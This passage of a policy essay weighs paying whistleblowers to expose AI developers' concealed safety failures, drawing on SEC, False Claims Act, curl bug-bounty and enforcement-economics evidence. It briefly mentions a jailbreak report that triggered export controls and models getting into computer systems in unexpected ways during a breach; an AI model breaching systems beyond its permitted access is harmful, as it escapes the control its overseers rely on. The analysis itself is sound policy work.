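Insiders also seem to help officials win larger cases. *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined all 1,133 cases that the SEC and the Justice Department brought over misleading company accounts between 1978 and 2012. A whistleblower had complained in 145 of them.

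In whistleblower cases, penalties averaged $77 million more for the company and $39 million more for its employees, and prison sentences were almost 22 months longer. The researchers controlled for the seriousness of each fraud, using measures such as how far the share price fell when the fraud was revealed and how many top executives were named. They estimate that whistleblowers added $16.9 billion in penalties, about a fifth of the total the two agencies imposed.

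The allowances may be incomplete, because employees are probably more willing to report an outrageous fraud than a borderline one, and judges punish outrageous frauds more heavily. In the early version, cases with a whistleblower also took about ten months longer from start to finish. The version that Call, Martin and colleagues later published, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, adds that regulators began proceedings sooner in these cases.

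For premise 4, the main limitation is that the SEC's award programme began only near the end of this period, so most of the SEC's informants could not have expected an award from it. The study is therefore good evidence that inside information is valuable to investigators, but it does not show whether money produces more of it. It also covers only frauds that officials pursued, so it leaves out tips they ignored.

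### Does money displace conscience?

Most experiments that directly test the effect of offering a reward find that it makes people more willing to report. In a laboratory experiment described in *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), rewards made participants significantly more likely to report a law-breaking manager. The money did not substantially weaken their other motives, such as the hope of public approval.

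Rewards do not always increase reporting. In *The incentives matrix* (2010), Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel gave employees descriptions of illegal conduct and varied the legal incentives for reporting it, comparing rewards with protection from retaliation, a duty to report and penalties for staying silent. In some cases a reward led to less reporting. *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* describes an experiment in which a financial incentive also discouraged people, in certain contexts, from reporting fraud promptly.

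In these studies, people mostly say what they would do or play games for small sums. In *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, Fiorin instead tested employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education, who could report colleagues for missing work. When he told them what penalties the absent colleagues might face, offering a reward lowered the share who reported someone from 15 to 10 percent. When he promised that the reports would not reach the government, a reward raised the share from 6 to 12 percent. Employees seemed to dislike being paid to hurt a colleague.

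An AI programme could reduce this aversion by directing fines at the company. An engineer who reports a skipped test might be less averse to a reward if the developer pays a fine than if a teammate loses their job. The sums in these experiments were also tiny compared with an SEC award, and small rewards are the most likely to do harm. Since Wallmeier's review found conflicting evidence on whether rewards displace other motives, a legislature could reasonably treat displacement as a risk and design the programme to limit it.

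Dey and colleagues found that people respond when a large reward becomes larger. This does not rule out the risk to moral motives, because any damage may occur when money is first offered.

### The British debate

In July 2014 Britain's two main financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, advised Parliament against copying the American programmes. They said there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also thought rewards would benefit only the few people whose information led to a fine, would be costly to administer, and might undermine companies' internal reporting systems.

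Lawyers who represent whistleblowers disagreed. Constantine Cannon's *Message to the UK* rejects the British claim that the success of the American programmes "is unclear", saying it "could not be any clearer". The firm relies partly on the programmes' results, but for the reasons above, recoveries cannot settle the matter. The regulators were right in 2014 that the evidence was thin, but most of the studies in this section came later. They weaken the first objection considerably, and the finding that internal reporting did not fall counts against the last. Spagnolo and Nyreröd, in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, reviewed the newer evidence on information, deterrence and administrative costs and found it "rather encouraging". The point about who benefits still stands, since most people who report never receive an award.

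Britain has since moved towards rewards, though not for breaches of financial regulation. In 2023 the competition authority raised its maximum payment for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. The following year the director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex fraud, argued for paying whistleblowers. In November 2025 the tax authority introduced a scheme modelled on American ones. It offers 15 to 30 percent of the tax collected because of a tip, provided the tip brings in at least £1.5 million.

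The tax scheme is cautious because the government pays only after collecting money it was owed. It gives little guidance on what to pay someone who reveals a danger that has not caused any loss.

### Rewarding the discovery of a danger

This record is difficult to apply to AI mainly because it mostly concerns fraud rather than safety. Engstrom, in *Whither Whistleblowing?*, observed that bounties had remained confined to fraud in government purchasing, securities and tax, despite calls to extend them to fields such as workplace safety and the environment. There are a few exceptions. American law rewards sailors who report illegal pollution from ships. In 2021 the US road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia were too slow to recall cars with faulty engines.

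Kim's case is a better precedent for AI than most False Claims Act suits. He exposed a public danger, and his reward came from penalties for breaking safety rules rather than from money stolen from the government. Congress could reward people who reveal concealed AI test results in the same way if it set a penalty large enough to share. But one award cannot show how many engineers would respond to such an offer, and AI developers' duties are new and vague, unlike the recall duties car makers have had for decades.

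A programme that copied the False Claims Act would base rewards on the wrong losses. Leder-Luis points out that whistleblowers who sue under the Act earn a share of past losses, although much of the benefit of a suit lies in preventing future ones. A withheld test result about biological weapons involves no past loss, but the future loss could be enormous. Leder-Luis suggests that the government could pay whistleblowers a share of the savings that follow their suits. That might work for Medicare, which can track its spending month by month, but nobody could calculate the savings from a biological attack that did not happen.

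Paying for accumulated losses also gives people a reason to wait, since a longer fraud produces a larger settlement. The risk that somebody else will sue first pushes them to hurry, and the SEC cut eight awards in 2025 because the tipsters had delayed unreasonably. Giving informants a share of a fine for each day of concealment would likewise tempt an engineer to let a dangerous model run for another month. The programme could avoid this by freezing the informant's reward at its value on the day they first learned of the problem, while the developer's fine continued to grow.

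Deterrence could also backfire in a way that it does not with Medicare. A hospital that fears whistleblowers can stop sending false bills, which benefits the public. A developer that fears a tip about an alarming test result could publish the result, or it could stop running tests that might produce one. Without those tests, capabilities that the developer would have known about and concealed would go undiscovered, making them harder for anyone to find. Rewards for exposing concealed results would therefore be safer if the law also required testing and penalised skipping a test at least as heavily as hiding its result.

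The size of the response to money is also hard to extrapolate to AI researchers. In Dey and colleagues' data, about 59 percent of the employees who sued were rank-and-file staff, and more than half of the suits concerned health care. A reward that persuades a billing clerk to sue may not persuade a researcher who holds millions of dollars in shares.

A government that set up an AI reward programme could collect more informative data than the SEC's annual totals by recording whether each tip told officials something new, how long the failure had been hidden, and whether anyone else was close to finding it. It could also introduce rewards for some violations a year or two before others. Researchers could then compare the two groups, as Dey and colleagues compared courts, to see whether the rewards had exposed failures that would otherwise have stayed secret.

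## False and weak claims, and who screens them

Any programme that pays for reports will receive many that produce no useful result. Premise 5 is that agencies, courts or companies can screen these out at an acceptable cost. That cost depends partly on what is wrong with the reports.

### What makes a report bad

A false report describes something that did not happen, because the sender lied or made a mistake. An unprovable report may well be true, but nobody can establish it. For example, an engineer may remember an alarming test result, but the company no longer has the file. A trivial report is accurate but hardly matters, like a complaint that Brooks Brothers marked its bow ties with expired patents. A duplicate report contains important information that officials already have.

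Only false reports accuse an innocent company, but they can easily come from honest people. An evaluator might report that a test was skipped, for example, without knowing that a contractor ran it. Duplicates take time to read but can be useful, since a second employee who independently describes the same skipped test makes the first more credible. Published figures rarely separate these categories and mostly show how many reports came in and how many led to a payment.

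### Tips to the SEC

The SEC received about 24,980 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2024, according to Arnold & Porter (2024), up from 12,322 two years earlier. Two people sent more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips. The SEC made awards to 47 people that year, or one for every 530 tips, and one for roughly every 230 if those two people's tips are excluded.

The SEC reported that it received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, up from the year before, and that the same two people sent about 12,000 of them. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third, to about 15,000, while the number of people who received awards rose by one.

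These ratios are a poor guide to how many tips were true. An award may come years after the tip, and many cases are too small to earn one. A tip about a real fraud earns nothing if the SEC lacks the staff to pursue it. The agency also refused awards to 275 people in 2025, but they had applied for awards in cases that the SEC had won or settled, so a refusal doesn't mean the allegation was false. The SEC can refuse, for example, because investigators never used the information or had asked for it before the person offered it.

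The two prolific senders are probably a smaller burden than one would expect from the totals, because staff can recognise their names. The SEC can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five people in 2025.

### Suits the government declines to join

In recent years the government has pursued about 22 percent of qui tam suits and recovered money from them, according to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026). Officials can seek to end the others, but Li (2025) reports in *Government Control over Qui Tam Suits and Separation of Powers* that several studies suggest they dismiss fewer than 5 percent of suits. The department used to average fewer than two motions a year to dismiss a suit over the relator's objection, but it filed at least 50 in the few years after a 2018 memo set out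 grounds for dismissal, according to Law360's *FCA Relator Pursuit Of DOJ's Declined Cases Is Vital* (2021).

*Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom 2013) examined some 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011 and found that the Justice Department's choices about which to join reflected the strength of the cases and were mostly not partisan, but also depended on how stretched the department was and who the defendant was. Critics of qui tam conclude that the suits the government declines to join had no merit, because most end in dismissal, but the department may have declined some for these other reasons. It was less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors, according to Stanford Law School. That is a bad sign for AI cases, since Meta and Google's parent company are both in the Fortune 100.

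The government's decision whether to join a case can also change the outcome. When the department joins, it can threaten to bar the company from future federal contracts, which gives the company a strong reason to settle. A relator suing alone can't make that threat, so a sound case may fail because the government declined it.

Some of the grounds for dismissal in the 2018 memo are unrelated to whether the allegation is true, such as protecting classified information, avoiding interference with an agency's policies and saving government resources. A relator with solid evidence about a model that an intelligence agency uses could lose the case because the government wants to protect classified information. Other relators lose because somebody else filed first or a newspaper had already printed the story.

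Still, the government's refusal to join a suit is some evidence that the suit is weak. Li argues that because officials so seldom dismiss suits, hundreds with limited merit go ahead each year in the name of the United States, and the government has to spend money monitoring them.

### Repeat relators and specialist lawyers

Critics also blame the volume of weak suits on people who make a business of filing them. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) studied the same period and mostly rejected this criticism. Relators who filed repeatedly won less often than people who filed once, but they recovered substantially more when they won. Law firms that specialised in representing relators succeeded more often than less experienced firms and exposed larger frauds.

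The result for law firms makes sense if lawyers earn a fee only when the case succeeds. A firm that took a hopeless case would then lose months of unpaid work, so it has good reason to turn the client away. An AI programme could get some of this screening free by letting lawyers take a share of awards. The screening would work poorly at first because few lawyers could judge a claim about a dangerous-capability test.

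Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, notes Engstrom's finding that business competitors who sue as relators often succeed but recover little. He suggests that a competitor may sue as part of a wider commercial dispute and care less about the size of the penalty. Frontier developers have the expertise to spot one another's safety failures, so a bounty open to companies might produce accurate complaints about minor breaches, filed mainly to delay a rival's release.

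### The surge in data mining

Engstrom's data end in 2011, before data miners began filing suits in large numbers. Since fiscal 2024 they have filed around 1,400 suits, more than 45 percent of the total. Relators of all kinds filed more than 780 suits in the first half of fiscal 2026, a pace that would set another record.

Many of these suits concern loans that the government made to businesses during the pandemic. Dinsmore's *DOJ's Civil Fraud Section Announces "FOCUS" Initiative, Bolstering FCA Enforcement Capabilities* explains that these loans suit data miners because the government published the loan records, and anyone could use other public sources to check whether a borrower was too large to qualify or in an excluded type of business.

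Cases about pandemic loans have led to about 840 settlements and judgments worth more than $850 million. The Department of Justice started the cases behind more than three-quarters of them, and infers that data miners succeed less often than its own lawyers. It may be right, since only officials can see the non-public loan records. But the department did not state how many suits each side brought, so their success rates can't be compared.

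AI tools have made it easier to search the data and write the complaint. *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave* (Bantz, 2026) quotes a defence lawyer who now sees 10 to 20 pages with citations where one paragraph used to be enough. A former federal prosecutor thinks the government is "getting overwhelmed". Length and citations used to be a rough sign of the work behind a complaint. Now officials have to read further to tell a careful complaint from a careless one.

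These errors also burden innocent companies. A lawyer in Bantz's article had a client that received a subpoena because the company looked unusual in the data. The client had to respond, and the investigation appears to have ended after it explained the figures. In this case government analysts had misread the data themselves, so leaving the analysis to officials would not have prevented the mistake.

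On 30 April 2026 the department launched the FOCUS initiative ("Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics"). It invites data miners to meet its civil fraud lawyers and explain why the patterns they look for reliably indicate fraud. They can file without attending a meeting, but the department will give priority to people who research their cases thoroughly. It advises them to learn the rules of the programme they are investigating and to consider innocent explanations before they sue.

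The department did not say what will happen to everyone else. Dinsmore expects that some may get a cursory investigation and a quick refusal. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) adds that ignoring the advice might give officials grounds to dismiss a suit. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the initiative does not address litigation funding, in which investors pay for a lawsuit. This funding could weaken lawyers' screening, because a funded firm loses less when it takes a bad case.

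In May the department also promised faster decisions on suits about fraud in state-run benefit programmes. It aims to finish its first review within 60 days, or 120 at most, and then decide whether to investigate further, let the relator proceed or dismiss the suit. It is more willing to let a relator proceed early if the case is neither novel nor complex. Almost any suit about an AI safety test would be novel and complex, so a similar rule would leave most of the work with officials.

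### Statistics with an innocent explanation

A hospital that bills Medicare for severe complications twice as often as its neighbours may be inventing complications or treating sicker patients. Federal appeals courts have held that statistics alone cannot support a fraud suit if they also fit an obvious lawful explanation. The company Integra Med Analytics lost on this ground in suits against two hospital groups, in the Fifth Circuit in 2020 and the Ninth Circuit in 2021.

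The same rule would stop many weak claims about AI. Someone could instruct an AI agent to compare every developer's safety framework with its published test reports and draft a complaint about each difference. Some differences would be violations, but others would arise because a company had renamed a test, combined it with another or decided that it did not apply to a small model. Under the appeals courts' approach, the person suing would need evidence against these explanations.

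But the rule would also stop some true claims. An outsider who correctly suspects that a company skipped a test often can't rule out innocent explanations without the company's records. Under an award programme, an agency could request those records.

Outsiders with expertise can succeed even in court. WilmerHale describes a settlement that resolved allegations of fraud related to research grants against the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. The whistleblower was reportedly a molecular biologist with no connection to the institute who examines published papers for errors and misconduct. A specialist who studied AI developers' safety reports as closely might do equally well.

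### AI-written reports about curl

The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet, has received large numbers of both false and true reports. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *The pressure* (2026) and other posts how AI changed the reports people sent him.

The curl project started a bug bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. More than 15 percent of reports used to be correct, but in 2025 that share fell below 5 percent as people submitted plausible descriptions of flaws that an AI model had made up. Volunteers or employees had to spend time disproving each false report.

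Stenberg tried several ways to filter reports before ending payment for them, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, and the number of reports fell substantially in the first month.

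The drop did not last. Stenberg reports in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April the project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, and 15 to 16 percent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all the senders seemed to be using AI, but the reports were now mostly very good. Developers of many other free programs told him they had seen the same change.

Money probably attracted some of the junk reports to curl, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Other free software projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen a comparable rise in reports. Good reports may have returned more because AI models improved than because curl ended its bounty.

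Accurate reports then became a burden too. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on them. In July the project accepted no vulnerability reports. Since 26 October it has kept only serious flaws private and asked people to post minor ones publicly, so that outsiders can help assess them, as Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*. More than 90 percent of past submissions would have counted as minor.

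An AI safety office would have fewer options, because it could not close for a month or ask the public to help assess a tip about biological weapons. It could sort reports by severity first, as curl does, but it should not rely on the sender's own rating. Stenberg says reporters almost never understate a flaw, and people who expect more money for a more serious danger will exaggerate.

### Screening a thousand tips

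Even an accurate screen lets through more false tips than true ones if true tips are rare. Suppose an AI safety office receives 1,000 tips, of which 20 are true, and its first review passes 90 percent of the true tips and 5 percent of the false ones. Investigators then receive 18 true tips and 49 false ones, so only 27 percent of the tips they receive are true, and two true tips are lost.

| Situation | True tips passed | False tips passed | Share of passed tips that are true |
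|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Twice as many false tips arrive | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Polished AI writing triples the share of false tips that pass | 18 | 147 | 11% |
| A stricter review passes 60% of true tips and 1% of false ones | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| 150 of the 1,000 tips are true, about the share at curl | 135 | 43 | 76% |

If each full investigation takes 200 hours of expert time, the 67 tips in the original example need 13,400 hours, or more than seven experts working for a year. At $200,000 per investigation, the office would spend $13.4 million, or about $744,000 for each of the 18 failures it confirmed. That is worth spending to uncover a concealed test result about biological weapons, but not a missed filing deadline.

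The stricter review would cut investigations by two-thirds but lose eight true tips instead of two. An office could use the strict standard for minor breaches and the lenient one for severe dangers, but it would need to base the choice on the evidence attached to the tip, because people would soon learn to allege severe dangers.

A second review can remove many of the remaining false tips with little extra work if it examines new evidence. A convincing false story may fool two reviewers who read only the tip. But the second reviewer can quickly check most claims about a skipped test by asking the company for one document, such as the log of that test.

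### Judging a tip about AI safety

Tips are much easier to check in some of the four test cases than in others. The skipped test in case (c) is the easiest, because the company either has results or does not, though someone may have to settle what the company promised in its framework. An unreported accident, case (a), usually leaves logs. In both cases, an investigator with ordinary technical training can do most of the checking.

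Checking the claim about a withheld result in case (b) requires finding the document and judging whether it shows a dangerous capability. Finding it may be simple, but judging it requires someone who understands both AI testing and a field such as virology. Few people do, and many of them work for developers or depend on developers for access to models. A reviewer who hopes to work for the company has a reason to accept its explanation, while one who works for a competitor has a reason to reject it.

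A claim to have discovered a new capability, case (d), may be the most expensive to check. The office has to repeat the test, perhaps many times, because a model can succeed once by luck. That requires computing power and access to the version originally tested, and the developer may have changed the model since then.

Confidentiality slows screening. Reviewers cannot ask a tipster's colleagues whether the story is true without revealing that somebody has talked. They may also need secure premises to handle test results about weapons. An office could use AI models to sort tips and find duplicates, but the best models come from the companies that the tips accuse. The office would have to run the models where their developers could not read the tips, and check the models' judgments against those of human reviewers.

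Beri and Baker do not study how tips are processed, but they note that an office needs enough staff and money to process them well, and that doing so attracts more tips. Poor processing could also be self-reinforcing. If good tips sit unread among hundreds of bad ones, employees with important information will hear that reporting is pointless, and the share of true tips will fall further.

### What each filter costs

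Keeping a complaint under seal protects an innocent company's reputation while officials check the facts, but it does not reduce the number of complaints.

A filing fee would discourage bulk submissions. At $100 a tip, each of the SEC's two prolific senders would have owed around $700,000 for 2024. But a data miner with a 1 percent chance of a $200,000 award would still pay, because the tip is worth $2,000 on average. Stenberg rejected a fee for curl because international payments and refunds create work and a fee would deter some people with real findings. An AI company employee's payment could also leave a record that reveals who sent the tip. An office could waive the fee for employees who report through a lawyer, and refund everyone whose tip raised a reasonable question.

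Requiring sworn statements deters people from lying but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. It also does little to stop someone determined to keep sending tips. The SEC already requires sworn statements, and two people still sent it thousands of tips. It is hard to punish an anonymous tipster for a false statement, which is one reason to require anonymous tipsters to use a lawyer who knows their identity.

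Cost-shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's legal bills. The False Claims Act allows this against a relator who pursues a clearly frivolous or vexatious case without the government. A broader rule would stop more weak suits, but it would deter employees most, because a frontier developer can spend far more on lawyers than an employee owns. For the engineer with $2 million to lose, a 10 percent risk of a $3 million legal bill would raise the necessary fine from $20 million to $23 million. The existing rule is the better model because it punishes people for bringing a hopeless case, not merely for losing.

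The strongest filter is an agency veto. Li would go further than current law and let a relator continue alone only if the Justice Department considered the case as good as one it would bring itself. This would remove many poor suits but also end the relator's right to continue alone. Engstrom's finding about Fortune 100 defendants suggests that this right matters. A compromise would let the agency dismiss a suit only after its technical staff had given the judge written reasons.

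At the other extreme, California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue over breaches of labour law and share the penalty with the state. They must first notify a state agency and pay a $75 fee, but they can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 65 days. The agency has no general power to dismiss the suit afterwards, so judges and the employers being sued do most of the screening. Advocates in a handful of states have been working on similar laws to enforce other rights, according to *The New Qui Tam*. If a state copied this model for AI, judges would have to decide which capability test results were alarming, with little help from specialists.

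### Whether developers would write less down

Bounties might also lead developers to keep fewer records. If any employee can earn millions by handing over a document, managers may tell staff to discuss safety worries by phone. Researchers might avoid writing "this result scares me" in a report, even about results that turn out to be harmless. With fewer written records, it would be harder for the company to learn from its own tests and for investigators to tell true tips from false ones.

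This worry is reasonable, but it applies to any inquiry that can obtain documents, including ordinary lawsuits and regulatory inspections. Bounties add to it because they give every colleague a financial reason to keep copies. The effect would probably be greatest on informal discussion, since a company can hardly run a large testing programme without storing the results.

The law could reduce the incentive to avoid records by requiring developers to keep the plan, raw results and release decision for every safety test, and by penalizing missing records as heavily as a bad result. A gap in the files would then be a violation whatever the test would have shown. The law should also state that an employee's written concern does not by itself prove wrongdoing by the company. Engineers at a careful company may raise 30 objections before a release and find that 29 are groundless. If a bounty hunter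 could win a case with any one of the 30, the company would learn to stop asking engineers for objections.

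## Bounties compared with regulators and auditors

Even good records help only if somebody reads them, normally a regulator. Premise 6 is that regulators and bounties together would find more than regulators alone. Economists have debated since the 1970s how much enforcement to leave to private enforcers who are paid from the fines, and their models give different answers for small and catastrophic offences.

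### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, made the classic economic case for private enforcement. According to Klerman, their main argument was that enforcers are harder to bribe if they keep the fines. Suppose an inspector on a fixed salary discovers that a developer has concealed an accident, and the fine is $1 million. The inspector gains nothing by reporting it, while the developer would pay up to $1 million for silence, so a bribe of $200,000 leaves both better off. If the inspector could keep the fine, the developer would have to offer more than $1 million, and paying the fine would be cheaper.

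Under their plan, private firms would investigate offences, prosecute the offenders and keep everything they won. A firm that lost would pay the defendant's legal costs.

Outright bribery is probably a small risk in AI regulation, but an official who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to be lenient. Existing award programmes only partly solve the problem, because they pay tipsters much less than the full fine, so a developer can offer a tipster more than the award to keep quiet and still save money.

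### When the fine attracts too many hunters

Landes and Posner (1974) replied in *The Private Enforcement of Law* that private enforcers would enforce the law too much. Suppose developers conceal 100 accidents a year, each causing $1 million of harm. Catching every one would be expensive, so the legislature sets the fine at $10 million and the agency catches ten. The average fine per accident is still $1 million, equal to the harm. If each conviction costs $500,000, the agency spends $5 million.

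If private hunters can keep the fines, the chance to earn $10 million for $500,000 of work attracts more of them. As the easy cases run out, convictions cost more, and hunters keep joining until the average conviction costs as much as it pays. If they are catching 40 accidents a year by then, they are spending $400 million a year, and the average fine per accident, including those not caught, is $4 million, four times the harm. This example ignores the accidents that the higher risk of being caught would deter. The legislature raised the fine to save money on enforcement, but the higher fine leads hunters to spend more. Developers might also cancel useful work that carries a small risk of an accident.

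Paying hunters less than the full fine would reduce their numbers, but it would also make it worthwhile again for offenders to bribe them. Landes and Posner also found that an offender who learns that a hunter is close can arrange to claim the bounty first and so recover most of the fine. A developer could do this through a friendly contractor, so an AI bounty programme would have to refuse to pay anyone acting for the company.

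They concede that they compared hunters with an ideal agency that knows exactly how much enforcement is best. They do not argue for real agencies.

### When the fine attracts too few

Bounty hunters are more likely to do too little about the worst AI dangers. Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, pointed out that private enforcers have to cover their costs, and successful deterrence leaves them few fines to collect.

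Suppose it costs $20 million a year to watch the large developers so closely that they break the law only twice. At California's maximum of $1 million per violation, bounty hunters would earn $2 million and give up. A public agency could continue at a loss, because preventing one biological attack would be worth far more than $20 million. Polinsky showed that when the harm is large enough and offenders can pay only limited fines, public enforcement is better even if it costs much more to achieve the same chance of catching an offender.

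This is a strong argument against relying on professional hunters, but it applies less to employees. An engineer who saw the alarming test result has already found it, so the reward doesn't have to pay for a search. It has to compensate for the damage to the engineer's career. Polinsky also found that when private enforcement is cheaper than public enforcement, the government can often correct the shortfall by paying enforcers an amount different from the fine, as a fund with fixed rewards would.

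### Powers that bounty hunters lack

A regulator can demand documents before it has proved anything, whereas a relator without the government's help usually has to get past a motion to dismiss first. A regulator with the right of entry can also inspect on a schedule, even when nobody suspects a problem. It can test a model before release, when there is still time to fix it, and keep the results in a secure building.

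Salaried officials can also spend time on a danger that will never produce a large fine, though they don't always do so. Lemos and Minzner (2014) observe that public enforcers assess billions of dollars in penalties each year despite having no direct stake in the money. An agency that seeks large penalty totals could neglect an urgent safety case that would bring only a small fine, as a bounty hunter would.

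### What the federal government can check

The US government can now examine some AI models before release, but the public cannot read the rules. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. Developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August without publishing it, so outsiders do not know, among other things, which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

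Officials have shown that they can restrict a model anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

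The government's action against Anthropic, its most forceful intervention of the year, does not show that official testing works. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the action to a jailbreak report, apparently from Amazon, rather than to a formal test.

The benchmark is also limited to cyber capabilities, so it would not reveal a withheld result about biological weapons. If a company never releases a model, a review designed around release may never cover it.

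A federal task force is planning a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, in October. A developer that doesn't report an incident therefore risks angering the government, which can be expensive, but there is no set fine from which to pay an informer.

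### California depends on tips already

The Carnegie Endowment's assessment describes California's approach as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check it. Ziosi concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

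The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Developers also don't have to submit their confidential summaries of internal risk every quarter, because they can specify "another reasonable schedule", according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

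The two assessments are compatible, because the law gives officials something to verify but few means of verifying it. California has in effect made whistleblowers part of its enforcement system without offering to pay them.

### Auditors whom the developer hires

Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028. The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire external auditors sooner, by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to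 finish.

An auditor can see far more than an outsider, but only if the company cooperates. In September 2026 Sam Altman said that giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" was "a great idea". Koch contrasts this with OpenAI's dismissal, weeks later, of a researcher who had been a contact for one of its evaluators. Koch argues that under a voluntary system a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Whatever the truth about that dismissal, an auditor learns little from staff who are afraid to talk.

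Legal duties can make auditors more useful. In Dyck and colleagues' data, auditors exposed a larger share of corporate frauds after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for them, although the sample was small. An AI auditor who owed a duty to the public and could lose a licence for ignoring a missing test would have more reason to report it than one who worked only under contract with the developer.

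In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes something between an auditor and a regulator. The government would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers that opted in would have to satisfy one of them. In return, they would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He also prefers rules for whole companies to rules for individual models, which would allow oversight to cover internal models.

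Developers might choose the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against this. A bounty could be another. If the law fined a certifier for approving a developer that it knew had skipped a test, the certifier's own staff could earn a share of the fine by reporting it.

### The European AI Office

The European Commission, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and fine a company that refuses. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

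In November 2025 the AI Office opened an online channel for whistleblowers, which accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language. It offers no reward. If the office published how many useful tips it received, other governments could see how much information a secure channel attracts without money, and better judge what a bounty would need to add.

### Markopolos and Madoff

A good tip helps only if the agency follows it up. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst in Boston, first warned the SEC about the investment manager Bernard Madoff in 2000. His employer had asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, and he found no honest way to produce such steady returns. In 2005 he sent the agency a memo titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", which listed about 30 warning signs. One was that the strategy would have required more options contracts than existed on the exchange.

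The SEC opened an investigation of Madoff in 2006 and closed it two years later without finding his fraud. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that staff had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992, and had never taken the basic step of checking with an independent third party whether his trades had happened. During the investigation, Madoff gave them the number of his account at the clearing house that would have held the shares, which he later said he had expected to expose him. He confessed in December 2008, when his clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist.

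More money for Markopolos would have made no difference. At the time, the SEC could reward only tips about insider trading. Markopolos reported Madoff even though he thought it highly likely that Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme and told the agency that, in that case, no reward would be due. The investigators needed someone who understood options trading and was willing to check Madoff's answers.

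An AI office could fail in the same way. Suppose an outsider shows that a developer's published results are too good to have come from the tests it describes, and the company replies with a confident technical explanation. An official who cannot assess the explanation will probably accept it. Obtaining the raw test logs would be the equivalent of checking with the clearing house. Ideally, the logs would come from the cloud provider whose computers ran the tests, so that the developer could not edit them first.

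A right to sue might have helped Markopolos get around the SEC, but only slightly. He had no inside documents, and a court could have dismissed his case before he obtained any. An employee with a copy of a withheld result would be in a much better position to continue a case alone.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

Opponents of bounties can object that rewards would give more people access to dangerous information. An engineer who copies a biological weapons test to claim a reward creates another file that could be stolen, and a lawyer and a judge may then need copies too. Developers also have legitimate trade secrets, and a rival could learn a great deal from an unreleased model's test results.

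The usual reply is that reports can go under seal to an office whose staff hold security clearances. California already keeps developers' incident reports out of its public records to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Since 2016, federal law has also given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity would not clearly cover an employee who reported a danger that did not involve breaking the law.

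A programme could also ask the tipster only to name the test, its date and the folder that holds the results. The office could then demand the file from the company, so the employee would not have to take any dangerous document out of the building. This works only if the office has the power to demand files and acts before anyone deletes them.

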